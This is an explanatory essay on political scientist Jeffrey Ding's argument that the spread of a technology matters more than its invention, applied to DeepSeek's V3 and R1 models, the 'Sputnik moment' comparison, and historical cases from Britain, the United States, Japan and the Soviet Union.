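# Jeffrey Ding on DeepSeek: innovation, diffusion and the Sputnik comparison

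## What did DeepSeek release, and why was it called a Sputnik moment?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that China can produce artificial intelligence (AI) close to the world's best, but not that it can use AI throughout its economy. In his theory, economic power depends more on the widespread use of a technology than on its invention. His view differs from that of the many Americans who in January 2025 compared DeepSeek's newest model to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

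### The two models and their cost

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions. Liang had been buying chips used to train AI models from the American company Nvidia since 2021, and he owned thousands of them before he started DeepSeek. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Charles Mok describes a Hangzhou firm with a flat organisation and a staff of new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Liang believed that Chinese technology companies had grown used to following others and lacked confidence rather than capital. He wanted to design new models, while most of his Chinese competitors built applications on models that other companies had published.

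On 26 December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Such a program learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write computer code. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models at the time. V3 was open-weight, so anyone could download its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the model on their own machines.

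DeepSeek's engineers explained in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) how they had kept the training cheap. They built V3 out of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which work on any given fragment of text, so the model uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory than the usual 16-bit ones, and wrote that they were the first to show this worked for so large a model. They also scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data passed between them. This helped because they trained on Nvidia's H800, whose connections to other chips were slower than those of the standard version. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls of October 2022. Ding said in The Star's *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley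 giants* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, that the shortage of chips had forced the engineers to train more efficiently.

The "six million dollars" in newspaper stories is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips used for training. DeepSeek ran 2,048 H800s for a little under two months on the main training run, which came to 2.664 million chip-hours. Two further stages, one to let the model handle longer texts and one to refine its answers, brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that makes $5.576 million.

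The figure is a reasonable account of V3's final training run, which is all DeepSeek's engineers claimed it to be. They wrote that it excluded their earlier research and trial experiments. Because it is a notional rent, it also excludes what the company paid for its chips. CSET, a centre for research on technology and security at Georgetown University, judged in its February 2025 newsletter that DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion in all. It cited an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that the company had access to at least 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips, roughly ten times the number in the V3 report.

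A fairer comparison is between individual training runs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make V3 several times cheaper, but not close to a hundred times. He added that training costs had been falling fast across the industry. Amodei runs a competitor and had some reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but even by his figures the saving was real.

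The second model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced the best-known model of this type, o1, only a few months earlier. DeepSeek's researchers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A preliminary version called R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. They next trained it on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful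 and less likely to do harm.

According to Mok, R1 matched o1 on standard tests and cost users about a tenth as much. It did not put DeepSeek ahead of OpenAI, which had already shown a stronger successor, o3, in December. Few people outside OpenAI could use o3 yet.

### The reaction

V3 had attracted attention from specialists and some press coverage, but the alarm came only in the week after R1, when DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's download chart in the United States and 51 other countries. On Sunday 26 January, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist known for the early web browser Netscape, posted "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". Christiaan Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the post the next morning, along with forecasts of a bad day for technology shares.

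Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January, more than forecast, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. Investors had valued it on the assumption that only a handful of firms could afford to build leading models and would need ever more of Nvidia's best chips. That assumption looked doubtful if 2,000 inferior chips were enough. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed, citing the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. Investors seem to have accepted Nadella's view. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day and had made up most of the loss by 20 February. CSET noted that the large AI developers had not scaled back their plans for computing capacity.

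Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took up the Sputnik comparison on the Senate floor. President Donald Trump, one week into his second term, called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". He also called the news "very much a positive development", because companies could now hope to get the same results for less money. Mok thought the political response was rather subdued compared with the panic on the stock market.

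### What the comparison asserts

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except send out radio beeps, but many Americans took it as a sign that their country was losing to its Cold War rival. The federal government responded with an expensive programme of technological development, which included a new space agency, NASA, and led to the moon landing of 1969. When DeepSeek appeared, a writer in The Free Press, an American online magazine, retold this story and credited the Sputnik shock with decades of American dominance across science and engineering.

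People who speak of a "Sputnik moment" usually make two claims. The first is that a single feat has revealed a rival's general lead, or at least shown that their own country's lead was an illusion. The second is that their country should respond as the United States did after 1957, with a crash effort to catch up. Someone can accept one claim and reject the other. They might grant that Chinese laboratories had caught up but doubt that a crash programme was the right answer, or they might want such a programme for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

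The original Sputnik also fits the diagnosis poorly. The Soviet Union reached orbit first without having the more advanced economy, and few people at the time thought it had. The columnist Fareed Zakaria used this point in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* to argue that DeepSeek was in some ways a much bigger event. Sputnik came from a state space programme, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that had done its work cheaply, in what Zakaria considers the most important technology for the future, despite years of American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. Americans had assumed that their money, chips and gift for innovation would keep them well ahead, and Zakaria thought this now looked like "hubris". He admitted it was unclear what the model had really cost, how far DeepSeek had drawn on American models to train it, and whether the Chinese government had quietly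 helped.

Another version of the argument starts from a saying in the technology industry that the United States is good at going from zero to one and China at going from one to a hundred, meaning that Americans invent technologies and the Chinese commercialise them. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) opens with this saying and treats DeepSeek as evidence against it, since a Chinese company had built a model as good as the leading American ones with a small fraction of the chips. If China was already better at commercialising technology and could now match the United States at inventing it, the United States would have little advantage left.

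Zakaria is surely right that AI affects far more of an economy than satellites did in 1957, and that a lead in it would be worth correspondingly more. But DeepSeek had not shown a lead. One firm had come within a few months of the best American models, using American chips. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from RUSI, a defence research institute in London, raises this reservation, arguing that China would need breakthroughs in making its own chips before it could compete with Western companies on level terms. R1's test scores also don't show how many Chinese factories, hospitals or small businesses will use such a model well. Readers of The Diplomat could set this aside because the saying about one to a hundred assumes that China is good at applying technology, an assumption Ding does not make.

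### Ding and his terms

Ding is an assistant professor of political science. He founded ChinAI, a newsletter on the Chinese AI industry, and wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book on how past industrial revolutions shifted power among the leading states. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, he summed up the book for Kaiser Kuo (2025) using the example of Iowa City, the university town in the American Midwest where he grew up. He said that the strength of the links between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities matters more than the brilliance of its Silicon Valleys.

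Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the standard example. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay he wrote before R1 appeared, he uses economists' definition of the term. A general-purpose technology has great scope for continued improvement, finds uses in most sectors of an economy, and depends on complementary inventions. Its benefits arrive only as people in the sectors that adopt it change their own products and methods. Electricity raised productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and other inputs, after engineers found better ways to generate power, manufacturers reorganised their factories, and other firms brought out refrigerators and washing machines. Ding counts AI as a general-purpose technology too, so he and Zakaria do not disagree about the stakes.

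Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, which for a general-purpose technology means across the whole economy. Ding distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to get such advances adopted widely by its firms, regions and sectors. Discussions of technological power tend to conflate the two. A country needs innovation capacity to design a better electric generator, but it needs diffusion capacity to bring current to thousands of ordinary workshops, train people to install and repair the motors, and persuade owners that rebuilding the shop floor will be profitable.

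A country may be strong in innovation but weak in diffusion, or the reverse. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding gives the example of the Soviet Union, which he says was a leader in electrical innovation, although by 1970 the United States had spread electricity more widely than any other country. He adds that the usual measures would miss this difference. Journalists and officials look at research spending, the international ranking of a country's top few universities, its most cited papers and its best-known AI start-ups, all of which measure innovation capacity. DeepSeek is a very good result by that standard. Ding would judge diffusion capacity by whether the work of companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek reaches small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or in an inland Chinese province such as Qinghai.

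The answer may take a long time to appear. Ding told the South China Morning Post that even in the United States, electrification did not raise productivity until four decades after the first electric dynamo, because it first required other inventions, such as the steam turbine.

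## Why does Ding think the spread of a technology matters more than its invention?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that economic leadership has gone to the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, even when others invented it. He studied earlier industrial revolutions looking for lessons about the competition over AI. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that the evidence weighed against the usual explanation of how technology makes countries powerful. That explanation, which he calls leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries.

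### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

The historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularise leading-sector theory, according to a review of Ding's book in the IMF's magazine (2024). Political scientists took it up too, including Daniel Drezner of Tufts University, who once wrote that great powers became hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted in another review, FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?*, 2024). Drezner has since accepted that scholars paid leading sectors too much attention, though he has other objections to Ding's book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Asia Policy, 2025).

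Ding told The Wire China that leading-sector theorists treat a country almost like a firm with a new product. A firm that releases the first smartphone can sell it worldwide at a high price until competitors copy it. The theorists think a country that creates a new industry similarly earns exceptional profits from exports for a few years and reinvests them, which makes its whole economy grow faster.

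Ding thinks most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come from the many industries that use it, and relatively few from the industry that produces it. He told ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, that AI is an entire field of research and that no country will control all the innovations in it. Several rivals will have excellent laboratories, so the advantage will depend on how the rest of each economy uses the results. Electric vehicles are different because they have one main use. In an interview for EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding suggested asking which of two technologies changes the other. AI will transform how electric vehicles are made, but better electric vehicles will do little for AI.

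He also expects the gains to come much later. In the leading-sector view, a new technology is worth most at the start, before other countries catch up. Ding thinks the four-decade wait for electricity was typical, because the users of a general-purpose technology have so much to change. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. Productivity improved little until they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory floor.

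The two theories therefore favour different institutions. If early breakthroughs in a few industries are decisive, a government should pay for advanced research, train brilliant scientists and stop its best ideas from leaking abroad. Ding argues in the book that it is "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most", so he thinks a government should build skill infrastructure, the education and training that widen the base of engineers able to apply the technology.

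### How training becomes power

Ding emphasizes engineers because they turn what early users have learned into standard methods that firms without exceptional talent can follow. A country with many competent engineers can therefore adapt a general-purpose technology to more industries, and people in those industries can develop the complementary inventions that make it profitable. Productivity then rises across the economy. If it rises faster than in rival countries for long enough, the country becomes the leading economic power. Ding told ITIF that such a lead eventually turns into military and geopolitical influence.

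He studied that last step separately with Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, by looking at how electricity affected war. Armed forces used electricity for coastal defences, communications, transport and supply, rather than for the rays that late nineteenth-century writers expected to sweep whole battlefields. An army therefore gained most by using electricity for many ordinary purposes.

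Ding told The Wire China that, besides skills, wealth, common technical standards and real competition between firms help a country adopt technology faster. He concentrated on skills partly because they affect everything else. That is a sensible reason, but focusing on skills makes his historical evidence harder to interpret, since a country that adopts a technology quickly often has several of these advantages at once.

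*Research*, Ding's annotated list of his publications, summarises the book's companion article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). Both the book and the article compare the two theories across the same three industrial revolutions. Ding had examined these revolutions at length in his Oxford thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), where he also considered whether foreign threats or different national forms of capitalism could explain the results.

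### Britain and its mechanics

Britain became the leading economy between about 1760 and 1840. Leading-sector theorists would look to cotton, and would expect British firms to have profited from inventions like the spinning jenny and the water frame before foreigners could copy them. Ding thinks Britain's growth came too late for early profits in one industry to be the cause, because productivity and industrial output did not begin to rise steeply until decades after the inventions.

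Ding gives the main role to cheap iron, which made it practical to mechanise work in many trades. He doubts that Britain had better inventors, since France was producing major inventions too. Britain's advantage was the number of people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics. Mechanics' institutes offered evening lectures, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs.

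The slow timing is good evidence against the leading-sector explanation but weaker evidence for the skills explanation, because anything that spread gradually through the British economy would fit the same timing. Ding told ECIPE that he was explaining only technology's part in Britain's rise, which leaves room for causes such as coal and overseas trade.

### The United States and German chemistry

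Between 1870 and 1914, the United States took economic leadership from Britain, even though Germany had the best chemists in the world and chemicals were one of the great new industries. Americans went to Germany for doctorates in chemistry. If leading sectors decided economic power, Germany should have done best in this period.

Ding's explanation is machine tools, which cut and shape wood and metal. As these tools became more precise, manufacturers could make interchangeable parts, so the owner of a broken rifle could replace the part instead of the whole rifle. American firms applied this method to one product after another, including sewing machines and bicycles. Their machines were not necessarily more advanced than European ones, but American firms adopted the method more enthusiastically, and the country trained more of the mechanical engineers who could make it work. Even in chemistry,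 Americans did well by applying basic processes in many industries.

Ding's own summary of the book complicates the contrast with Germany, because it says that America and Germany both overtook Britain. A lead in chemistry may well have helped Germany, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that wide use of machine tools helped the United States more. Ding also relies on machine tools even though electricity, his standard example of a general-purpose technology, belongs to the same period. Electricity took about four decades to raise American productivity, which was too late to explain a change of leadership before 1914.

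### Japan and the computer

The Japanese case is the most useful for choosing between the theories, because the change of leadership that many expected never happened. Japan's productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to, at its closest, 5% below it. By the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. Ding found that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, so a leading-sector theorist would have predicted that Japan would overtake the United States.

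Japan stopped catching up with the United States in the 1990s. Ding attributes this to the slow spread of computers outside the industries that made them, above all in services. The gap in computer use between the two countries grew during that decade, which he traces to education. Japan's government tried to control the software engineering curriculum centrally and build up a few centres of excellence, while American universities could each decide how to teach computing and produced a much wider pool of software engineers.

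Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, consider Japan the case that best separates the two theories. Japan dominated new industries without using the new technology widely, which shows that the two don't always go together. The case is strong evidence against leading-sector theory, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for Japan's stagnation. The country's property and stock-market bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, and firms with heavy debts had less to spend on computers.

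### The test on other countries

Three cases are a small sample, and Ding's book adds a chapter, not in the thesis, that compares a wider range of countries, most of them not great powers. He found that countries with better training in software engineering also made more use of computers, as his theory predicts.

This makes it less likely that the link between skills and adoption is an accident of American and Japanese history. But it tests only the first part of Ding's argument. A country can computerise thoroughly without gaining a productivity lead over its rivals, and most countries in such a sample have no prospect of becoming great powers. Wealth could also explain the link, because a rich country can afford both more engineering degrees and more computers. Ding told The Wire China that countries with a higher GDP per head tend to adopt new technologies faster, so the strength of the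 result depends on how well the analysis controls for wealth.

### The objections in Asia Policy

The reviewers in Asia Policy were mostly sympathetic. Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, pointed out that historians of technology had long wanted to shift attention from invention to use, and Ding agreed that he had drawn on their work. The harder questions were about how the theory could be used.

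Drezner complained that people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy. If so, the theory can explain the past but can't tell a government which technology to spread. Ding acknowledges this danger in his book. About 20 years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy, and it has not yet done so.

Ding replied that researchers have found early signs. One method, by the economist Sergio Petralia, is to count how many technical fields appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. In an earlier essay, Ding cited a study of job advertisements that suggested machine learning was more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

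This reply successfully defends treating AI as a general-purpose technology, but it gives less support to using the theory to predict who will win. The usual list of past general-purpose technologies is the steam engine, electricity and the computer, but only the computer has the central role in any of Ding's cases. In the others, he gives that role to cheap iron and machine tools. Someone in 1880 who correctly identified electricity as the technology of the future would still have missed machine tools, which on Ding's account were about to put the United States ahead of Britain.

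Drezner's other complaint was that Ding had left out politics. Adopting a new technology creates winners and losers, and the benefits may take decades to arrive, long after the politicians who backed the technology have left office. Ding answered that governments can sometimes plan that far ahead. His example was the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that supports semiconductor manufacturing and authorises money for technical training, though he added that the training programmes would matter only if the government fully implemented them. He had already told ITIF that these programmes were not a priority and that the Commerce Department was more concerned with export controls, so his example supports Drezner's argument at least as much as his own.

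Ding has the beginnings of a political explanation. The semiconductor industry can lobby for policies that support it, whereas a policy to spread technology benefits every city and sector, but none of them enough to fight for it. He also suggested that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demands for skills. But he presented these as ideas for further research, so he effectively conceded the point. He was less patient with the complaint that politicians would find his advice hard to follow. He wrote that his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers, and that acting on the answer was theirs.

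Wei and Solingen wanted criteria for identifying which institutions work before the outcome is known. Without them, one might call a country's training system effective simply because the technology spread. Ding conceded that he had not specified such criteria. He said the institutions had changed in form, from evening lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science, and only their function of broadening and standardising engineering knowledge had stayed the same.

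This is a real gap, but it does not make the theory circular. Researchers can count a country's trained engineers without knowing how widely it uses computers, and Ding's comparison across countries depends on measuring the two separately. He cannot yet tell an education minister whether to pay for evening classes, technical colleges or more university places.

David Kang of the University of Southern California challenged one of the cases most directly, arguing that Japan could never have overtaken the United States because it had too few people. He put Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so the average Japanese person would have had to produce three times as much as the average American for the two economies to be equal in size. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American GDP per head to match the American economy.

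Ding replied, correctly, that Japan had about half of America's population, and he argued that size alone is the wrong measure. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* he had defined a great power as an economy that is both large and advanced. He now cited the political scientist Michael Beckley, who measures power by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head. With four times America's population, China would need only a quarter of American GDP per head to have an equally large economy, but its score on Beckley's measure would be a quarter of America's. To match America's score, it would need half of American GDP per head, since 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. So Ding is right that Kang set the bar for China too low.

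The same calculation supports Kang's view of Japan, though. With half of America's population, Japan would have needed a GDP per head about 41% above America's to draw level by this calculation. Ding says Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of America's in the early 1990s, when its total GDP reached 71% of America's. These two figures cannot use the same prices, because half as many people producing 85% as much each would make an economy about 42% as large. The 71% evidently reflects the exchange rate when the yen was very strong.

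Ding compares Japan's peak GDP, as a share of America's, with China's current 65% and concludes that China has further to go than Japan had at its peak. That is correct at market exchange rates. But adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's economy is already larger than America's, while Japan's never reached half the size of America's. Ding's reply therefore doesn't refute Kang's claim that China is a much bigger challenger than Japan ever was.

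Ding makes a stronger point when he says he was interested in productivity. Japan had about half of America's population both while it was catching up and after it stopped, so population cannot explain why it stopped. Kang's other explanation was that Japan had grown complacent and its governments had avoided necessary reforms. By his figures, Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding did not answer this argument, and a failure to reform could have discouraged Japanese service firms from investing in computers, just as a shortage of software engineers could.

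## What does Ding say DeepSeek shows about China, and what does it leave open?

Ding thinks he underestimated how quickly Chinese companies could reach the frontier of AI. But he did not conclude from DeepSeek's success that China had become better at spreading technology through its economy. His doubts about that come from measurements he made before DeepSeek released V3 or R1.

### How Ding measures the two capacities

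In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), an article in the Review of International Political Economy, Ding argues that assessments of China should give more weight to diffusion capacity. He had already explained his method to a congressional commission in February 2023, in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, publishes a Global Innovation Index that ranks countries on many indicators. Ding took the 2020 edition and sorted indicators into two groups. For innovation capacity he used measures such as the research spending of a country's top three firms and the quality of its top three universities. For diffusion capacity he used measures such as the adoption of information technology and the strength of links between businesses and universities.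 He then averaged each country's ranks within each group:

| | Innovation capacity (average rank) | Diffusion capacity (average rank) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranked about two places behind the United States on innovation capacity and about twenty behind on diffusion capacity. Ding calls this combination of strong innovation capacity and much weaker diffusion capacity a diffusion deficit. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, but the gap was 15 places, compared with 33 for China.

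Some of China's deficit may come from its size. A country of 1.4 billion people has many firms and universities from which three outstanding ones can emerge, whereas an adoption rate is an average over everyone. Income matters too. In *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast episode recorded in about the spring of 2025, Ding said that the deficit should not be very surprising in a poorer country. It still counts as a deficit under Ding's theory, which depends on how widely firms use a technology, whatever the reason. But it could shrink as China grows richer, even if the Chinese government never takes his advice about training engineers.

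Ding gave more direct evidence to the Senate in September 2023, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), more than twice the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. Chinese businesses were also slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and important kinds of industrial software. Ding acknowledged that China had spread high-speed rail and mobile payments very widely, but considered them exceptions. His figures were already old. The index dated from 2017, and Chinese firms had had five years to adopt cloud computing since the 2018 survey.

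He also tried to measure skill infrastructure. Other researchers had pointed to China's huge number of computer science graduates, but Ding objected that this didn't account for the quality of their education. He counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 and China had 29. This is a rather odd test of whether a university can train ordinary engineers, because publishing at such a conference is a research achievement. The count also doesn't reflect how many students each university teaches.

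Ding told the commission that the capacities to innovate and to diffuse technology often go together, since a country that invents a method has a head start in using it, and foreigners may struggle to copy it without the inventors' practical knowledge. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he described his indicators only as "more closely aligned" with one capacity or the other. He said even the research budgets of the top three firms might have some connection to diffusion.

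DeepSeek's success is relevant to the indicators that cover top firms and their research. It showed what a leading Chinese firm could do, though it would hardly have raised China's score on research spending, because DeepSeek was small and comparatively cheap to run. It did not change the share of small firms that used cloud computing. On Ding's definition, DeepSeek's immediate effect was therefore to widen China's diffusion deficit, because it improved the country's innovation capacity but not its diffusion capacity.

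### The Soviet precedent

Ding's historical example of a diffusion deficit is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. He wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that by 1970 the Soviet Union was spending a larger share of its national income on research than any other country. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Sputnik was one of many Soviet feats, and scholars and policymakers came to regard the country as a rising technological power.

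Ding cites a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that no major Soviet industry matched the United States or Western Europe in the average technology it used. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing. Ding told ChinaTalk in 2023 that the Soviet Union did well at "mission-oriented breakthroughs like Sputnik" but could not computerise its economy at scale. He blamed central planning, which made it hard for new methods to spread from one part of the economy to another.

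The CIA's conclusion is particularly good evidence for Ding's argument because it shows that analysts could detect the weakness at the time by looking at ordinary factories. He goes too far in saying that the failure to computerise ultimately led to the Soviet Union's collapse, which had many other causes. The Soviet case shows that a country can lead in innovation while lagging badly in diffusion. It is weaker evidence about China, where private firms compete for customers and can buy technology abroad. Ding said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that China was "much better on this front than the Soviet Union", though he thought the party-state still exercised too much control over technology.

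Ding made his remarks about Sputnik before DeepSeek released V3, so they are not a reply to Andreessen. If they apply to DeepSeek, its achievement could be real and still be a poor guide to China's economic prospects.

### What Ding said in 2025

In January, Ding put DeepSeek's efficient training down to the shortage of chips. He later came to see it as part of a wider trend of Chinese companies building smaller models that needed less computing power to train and run. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba was already outperforming Meta's on many tests in late summer 2024.

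In his ChinAI newsletter, Ding soon turned to the practical problems of using DeepSeek's models. The 3 February issue was about DeepSeek and export controls. Later issues covered tests of 18 companies that offered access to the models (24 February) and whether Chinese AI chips could run them (10 March).

On 27 March, in the ChinaPower Podcast's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), Ding repeated that the United States was better placed to spread AI across its economy. His reason was that more American institutions met his standard for training engineers. He also said that China favoured innovation while neglecting broad technical education.

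Three days later, in Fortune's *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead*, Ding said of China's ability to make cutting-edge breakthroughs, "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong" (Gordon, 2025). He thought the gap had visibly begun to close in the autumn of 2024, especially among open-weight models.

Ding's mistakes are clearest in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. They argued against the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead in AI. In a passage that Ding quoted to the Senate, they wrote that in large language models "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors". They thought Chinese laboratories depended on Western ones for new approaches, had too little good Chinese-language training text, and worked under political limits on speech. The laboratories also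 depended on foreign chips. Among the Chinese models the researchers examined, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.

This may have been a fair description of 2023. But Ding also told the Senate that America's lead in AI capabilities "should endure", and by January 2025 the lead was down to months. A week before V3 appeared, he told EIG that the essay had shown China to be "still very much a fast follower". That description has held up better than the estimate that the lead was years long. R1 was an excellent model, but of a type that OpenAI had introduced, and it was built on V3, which DeepSeek had trained with Nvidia chips. Ding and his co-authors had identified real obstacles but overestimated how much these would slow Chinese companies.

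Ding's admission that he was mistaken concerns China's capacity to innovate, so it does not test what he had said about diffusion in the same week. But the mistake is a reason to be cautious about his view of diffusion too. He had expected problems with chips, data and censorship to keep Chinese laboratories far behind, and the laboratories found ways around them. Chinese firms might also find ways around a shortage of trained engineers.

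DeepSeek may have reduced one obstacle to diffusion. In 2023 Ding told the Senate that China had a large "implementation gap", because companies had not made large language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. R1 was free to download and inexpensive to use. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Ding accepted that people can share code much faster than engineers could once build power lines and generating stations, and saw this as a reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. He added that AI still needs complementary inventions, such as chips that would let a phone or tablet run a fairly large model. Even with a cheap model, a factory still needs an engineer to adapt it to the work done there.

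Ding's best argument for separating the two questions comes from research on the richer economies of the OECD. In the same interview, he said this research had found that leading firms now adopt foreign inventions sooner than they used to, but the rest of their country takes longer to catch up with them. If the same is true of China, which was not among the countries studied, it was unsurprising that DeepSeek could follow OpenAI so quickly, and ordinary Chinese firms could still take a long time to follow DeepSeek. Ding said innovation without enough diffusion would likely lead to a top-heavy economy, in which the coastal provinces and largest cities pull further away from everywhere else.

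### The arms-race comparison

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Ding's explicit criticism of Cold War thinking is about the arms race comparison. He thinks it encourages people to imagine AI weapons as "discrete, countable, bomb-like technologies". During the Cold War, Americans could worry about a "missile gap" because missiles can be counted, and the side with more might have an advantage. AI does not come in comparable units. Armed forces and businesses will build it into many different systems, so Ding prefers to compare it to electricity. He accepts that the United States and China are competing and that each wants better AI than the other.

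Ding says some American policymakers fear that one country's AI will become good enough at hacking to disable an enemy completely. He responds with the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The computers controlling the centrifuges had no connection to outside networks, so the attackers needed someone to carry the worm in. They also had to build a replica of the site, and the software was a small part of the total cost. Ding adds that AI will help defenders find and close weaknesses. The Stuxnet example works well for heavily protected targets but is less reassuring about hospitals, banks and power companies. Many of these have important systems online, and cheaper attacks on them could do great damage without deciding a war.

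This criticism does not address much of the Sputnik comparison. Andreessen and Zakaria were not comparing numbers of weapons, and someone can believe that DeepSeek revealed a broader Chinese strength without thinking of AI as a weapon. Ding's point about electricity is more relevant to that belief. He noted that engineers in several countries developed the first industrial generators at about the same time, so having one did not distinguish the country that eventually benefited most.

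Ding also told the commission that his concern was economic growth, and that a focus on innovation might be right for judging prestige, control over supply chains or military power. The Sputnik comparison may therefore partly hold, since DeepSeek raised China's prestige as Sputnik had raised the Soviet Union's.

Comparisons with Cold War races carry a further danger. Ding thinks officials in China and the United States each believe the other country's AI policy is more coordinated than it is. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he gave the example of two Chinese researchers who saw a unified strategy in the lists of critical technologies kept by different American agencies. Ding, who knew the American side, thought the lists were haphazard. If each government responds to a plan the other does not have, both may start the kind of crash programme they feared from each other.

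### Running fast

Ding told the ChinaPower Podcast that the United States should focus on "running fast" rather than restricting China's access to advanced technology. He recommended more places to train AI engineers, partnerships between government and business, and help for small and medium-sized firms that want to adopt AI. His advice had changed little since 2023, when he urged the commission to "keep calm" about China and to support community colleges. He also proposed applied technology centres and advisers to visit small businesses. He suggested to ChinaTalk that a wide range of universities, not only the best, get access to computing power, and mentioned vouchers to help small companies learn from leading firms.

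He also told ChinaTalk that immigration was part of the reason America succeeded in the computer age. The United States benefited from the many foreigners who came to study and work, he said, while Japan was relatively closed. By the same reasoning, American universities should stay open to Chinese students. Some will take their skills home, and Ding has described how graduates returning from abroad helped build China's technology industry. But those who stay add to the supply of engineers that, in his theory, American power depends on.

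The case for training more engineers is stronger than the case against restricting chip exports, and a government can do both at once. Running models also requires chips, and a country needs a great many if millions of its firms are to use AI. Export controls could therefore slow diffusion in China, which by Ding's theory should matter more than slowing DeepSeek's research. Ding could answer that the shortage has pushed Chinese companies towards the small, efficient models that small businesses need. Controls probably have both effects, and DeepSeek's success is evidence only that companies can respond to them with better engineering.

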